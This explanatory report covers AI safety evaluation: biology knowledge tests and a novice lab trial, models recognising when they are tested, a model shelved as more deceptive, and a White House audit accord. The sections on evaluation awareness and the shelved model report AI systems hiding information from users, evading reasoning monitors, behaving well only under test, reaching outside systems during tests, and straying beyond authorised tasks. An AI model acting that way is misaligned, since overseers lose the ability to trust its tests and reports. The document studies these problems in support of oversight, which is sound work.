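Many safety tests check whether a model has dangerous knowledge. Models outscored human experts on some of these tests well over a year ago. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues gave virologists questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialties. The virologists averaged about 22%, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test.

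The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Every model scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the human experts. Beam's developers say the virology test measures risky knowledge but doesn't show whether a model could guide someone through an act of misuse from start to finish.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something closer to what people fear. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt five tasks in a laboratory that imitated a standard virology procedure. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Participants in both groups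 were not allowed to ask another person for help.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI made no significant difference in the laboratory, even though models of the same generation had outscored virologists on written tests. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and a novice may not know which detail of a failed experiment to describe to the model.

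So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most striking case was growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

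There are also good reasons to doubt that the finding applies to today's models. All three companies have since released much stronger models, which may be better at working out what a beginner has done wrong. People now have more practice using them than participants got from the trial's four hours of training. A novice's manual skill may also matter less in future if robots do the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models match or beat human experts. Its developers also had an OpenAI model from 2025 write and run instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled pieces of DNA.

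However, the trial may overstate the help available to an ordinary customer, because the public doesn't normally get models with the filters off. It also doesn't measure the help a model would give people who already have some training in biology, who might find a knowledgeable assistant more useful.

A low score on a knowledge test is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that does badly even when evaluators try hard to get the best out of it probably can't coach anyone through difficult laboratory work. But most frontier models now do well, and a model that does well might or might not be able to coach someone. A laboratory trial tests this ability more directly, but an evaluator with three weeks before a launch can't run one. Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after the experiments ended.

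### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the drive cycle used in emissions tests. A language model may learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. For example, a test message might contain a password and an obvious temptation to misuse it, which is unlike most people's everyday work.

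In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish tests from real use by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

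The model in that study had been asked to look for tests. Anthropic reported a more natural measure the same year. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated alignment check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. It probably recognised tests more often than that, since a model can do so without writing it down. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

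OpenAI and Apollo found a similar effect when they trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model mention more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have been confined to tests.

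These models are old now, and the problem seems to have grown. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two findings are worse together, because reading the reasoning is one of the main ways to tell whether a model has recognised a test.

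OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. This may be progress, but the rate could also fall because the newer model recognises more tests. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8%. If the next model behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure about 1.5%, roughly half the earlier rate, even though users will see no improvement.

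But a model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists other incidents from Anthropic and Meta in which models reached outside systems during tests. A model may also mistake real work for a test and behave well when it didn't need to.

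Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from records of real use, much as regulators moved car testing from the laboratory to the road. They can also study what models do after release. Both methods require data that only the developer has, which an evaluator with two weeks of black-box access won't see.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these problems, safety tests can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

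One model's failure, at a time when delay was expensive, is good evidence that the tests can distinguish between models. Evaluation awareness, however common, did not enable that model to pass.

But OpenAI chose these internal tests, set the pass mark and decided what to do about the result. There seems to be no public evidence that an outside evaluator influenced the decision. Another company could have seen the same results and released the model.

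GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the news. OpenAI may well have fixed the problems, or the new model may partly be better at being tested. The findings on evaluation awareness make the second explanation difficult to rule out from test results alone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

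1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that models don't hack into systems or gain unintended access.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
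4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The outside auditor therefore has to give an opinion on the company's controls, which is closer to a SOC 2 report than to a finding that a model is safe. Suppose a company has software that raises an alarm when a model tries to leave its test environment. An auditor could confirm that the software is running and that staff answer every alarm within an hour. But if the software detects only half of the attempts, the auditor has to decide whether it is "working", and the accord gives no guidance on how to decide.

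The accord also doesn't define who can do the audit. An accounting firm might satisfy the third layer by interviewing managers and METR by attacking the models, and readers could learn very different things from each. Desai points out that the accord doesn't say what qualifications or independence an auditor needs or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could even hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells audits of this kind, but the omissions are real. The accord leaves the audit's scope open, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino reports them, requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

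*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

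Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards. Each company will apparently write the standards for its own controls, as with ISO/IEC 42001. If auditors want to see the controls working over a period, as in a Type II SOC 2 report, they will need at least a few more months.

People already think the audits cover more than the companies promised. The headline of Stan's article says the auditors monitor "model safety", but the article lists that as the internal team's job and says only that the company will hire an auditor.

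Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which had pursued TRUSTe for claiming to have done reviews that it never carried out. A company that falsely advertised an audit under the accord could presumably still face a similar case.

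The accord improves on earlier practice in one respect. Outside evaluators had mostly tested models, but six large developers have now said that someone should examine the company's controls and report to its board. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", which seems fair.

### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay enough to attract experts, but government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors, fine them and take away their accreditation. One inspection method they suggest is having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

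The PCAOB's record is mixed. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail, so inspection finds problems but doesn't necessarily fix them. A body with real powers would also need legislation. According to Duball, Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so such a body is unlikely to exist soon in the United States.

Accreditation of individual auditors and their firms could start without a new law. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in specialties such as biosecurity. They hope to recruit academics, who have many of the skills and could use the income. Accreditation would help buyers avoid incompetent auditors, but it would do less about competent auditors who want to please their clients. The card industry's council had approved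 four of the scanning companies that passed a shop full of security flaws.

A third approach is for evaluators to write standards themselves. METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication. The standard is modest and takes little effort to follow, and it would give readers much of the information they currently can't get. But the forum can't make a company agree to such terms, and if its members refuse to work without them, the company can hire someone else.

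Commercial assurance firms want rules too. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. A-LIGN, which certified Automation Anywhere, argues in the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both firms already hold accreditations and would benefit from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. But they are right about the danger of undercutting, which seems to have happened among Gujarat's auditors.

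None of these proposals by itself changes who pays. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have lost Andersen both fees. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator, but don't recommend one because they consider the evidence too limited. Their AAL-3 would, however, require someone other than the audited company to pay. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult because there are so few evaluators and most specialise in one kind of risk.

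Audits may become mandatory before anyone settles these questions. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to get independent evaluations of their most capable models if they can find qualified evaluators. Such requirements create demand for auditors much faster than anyone can train them, and some companies will accept whoever is available.

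Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so detailed rules could also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.
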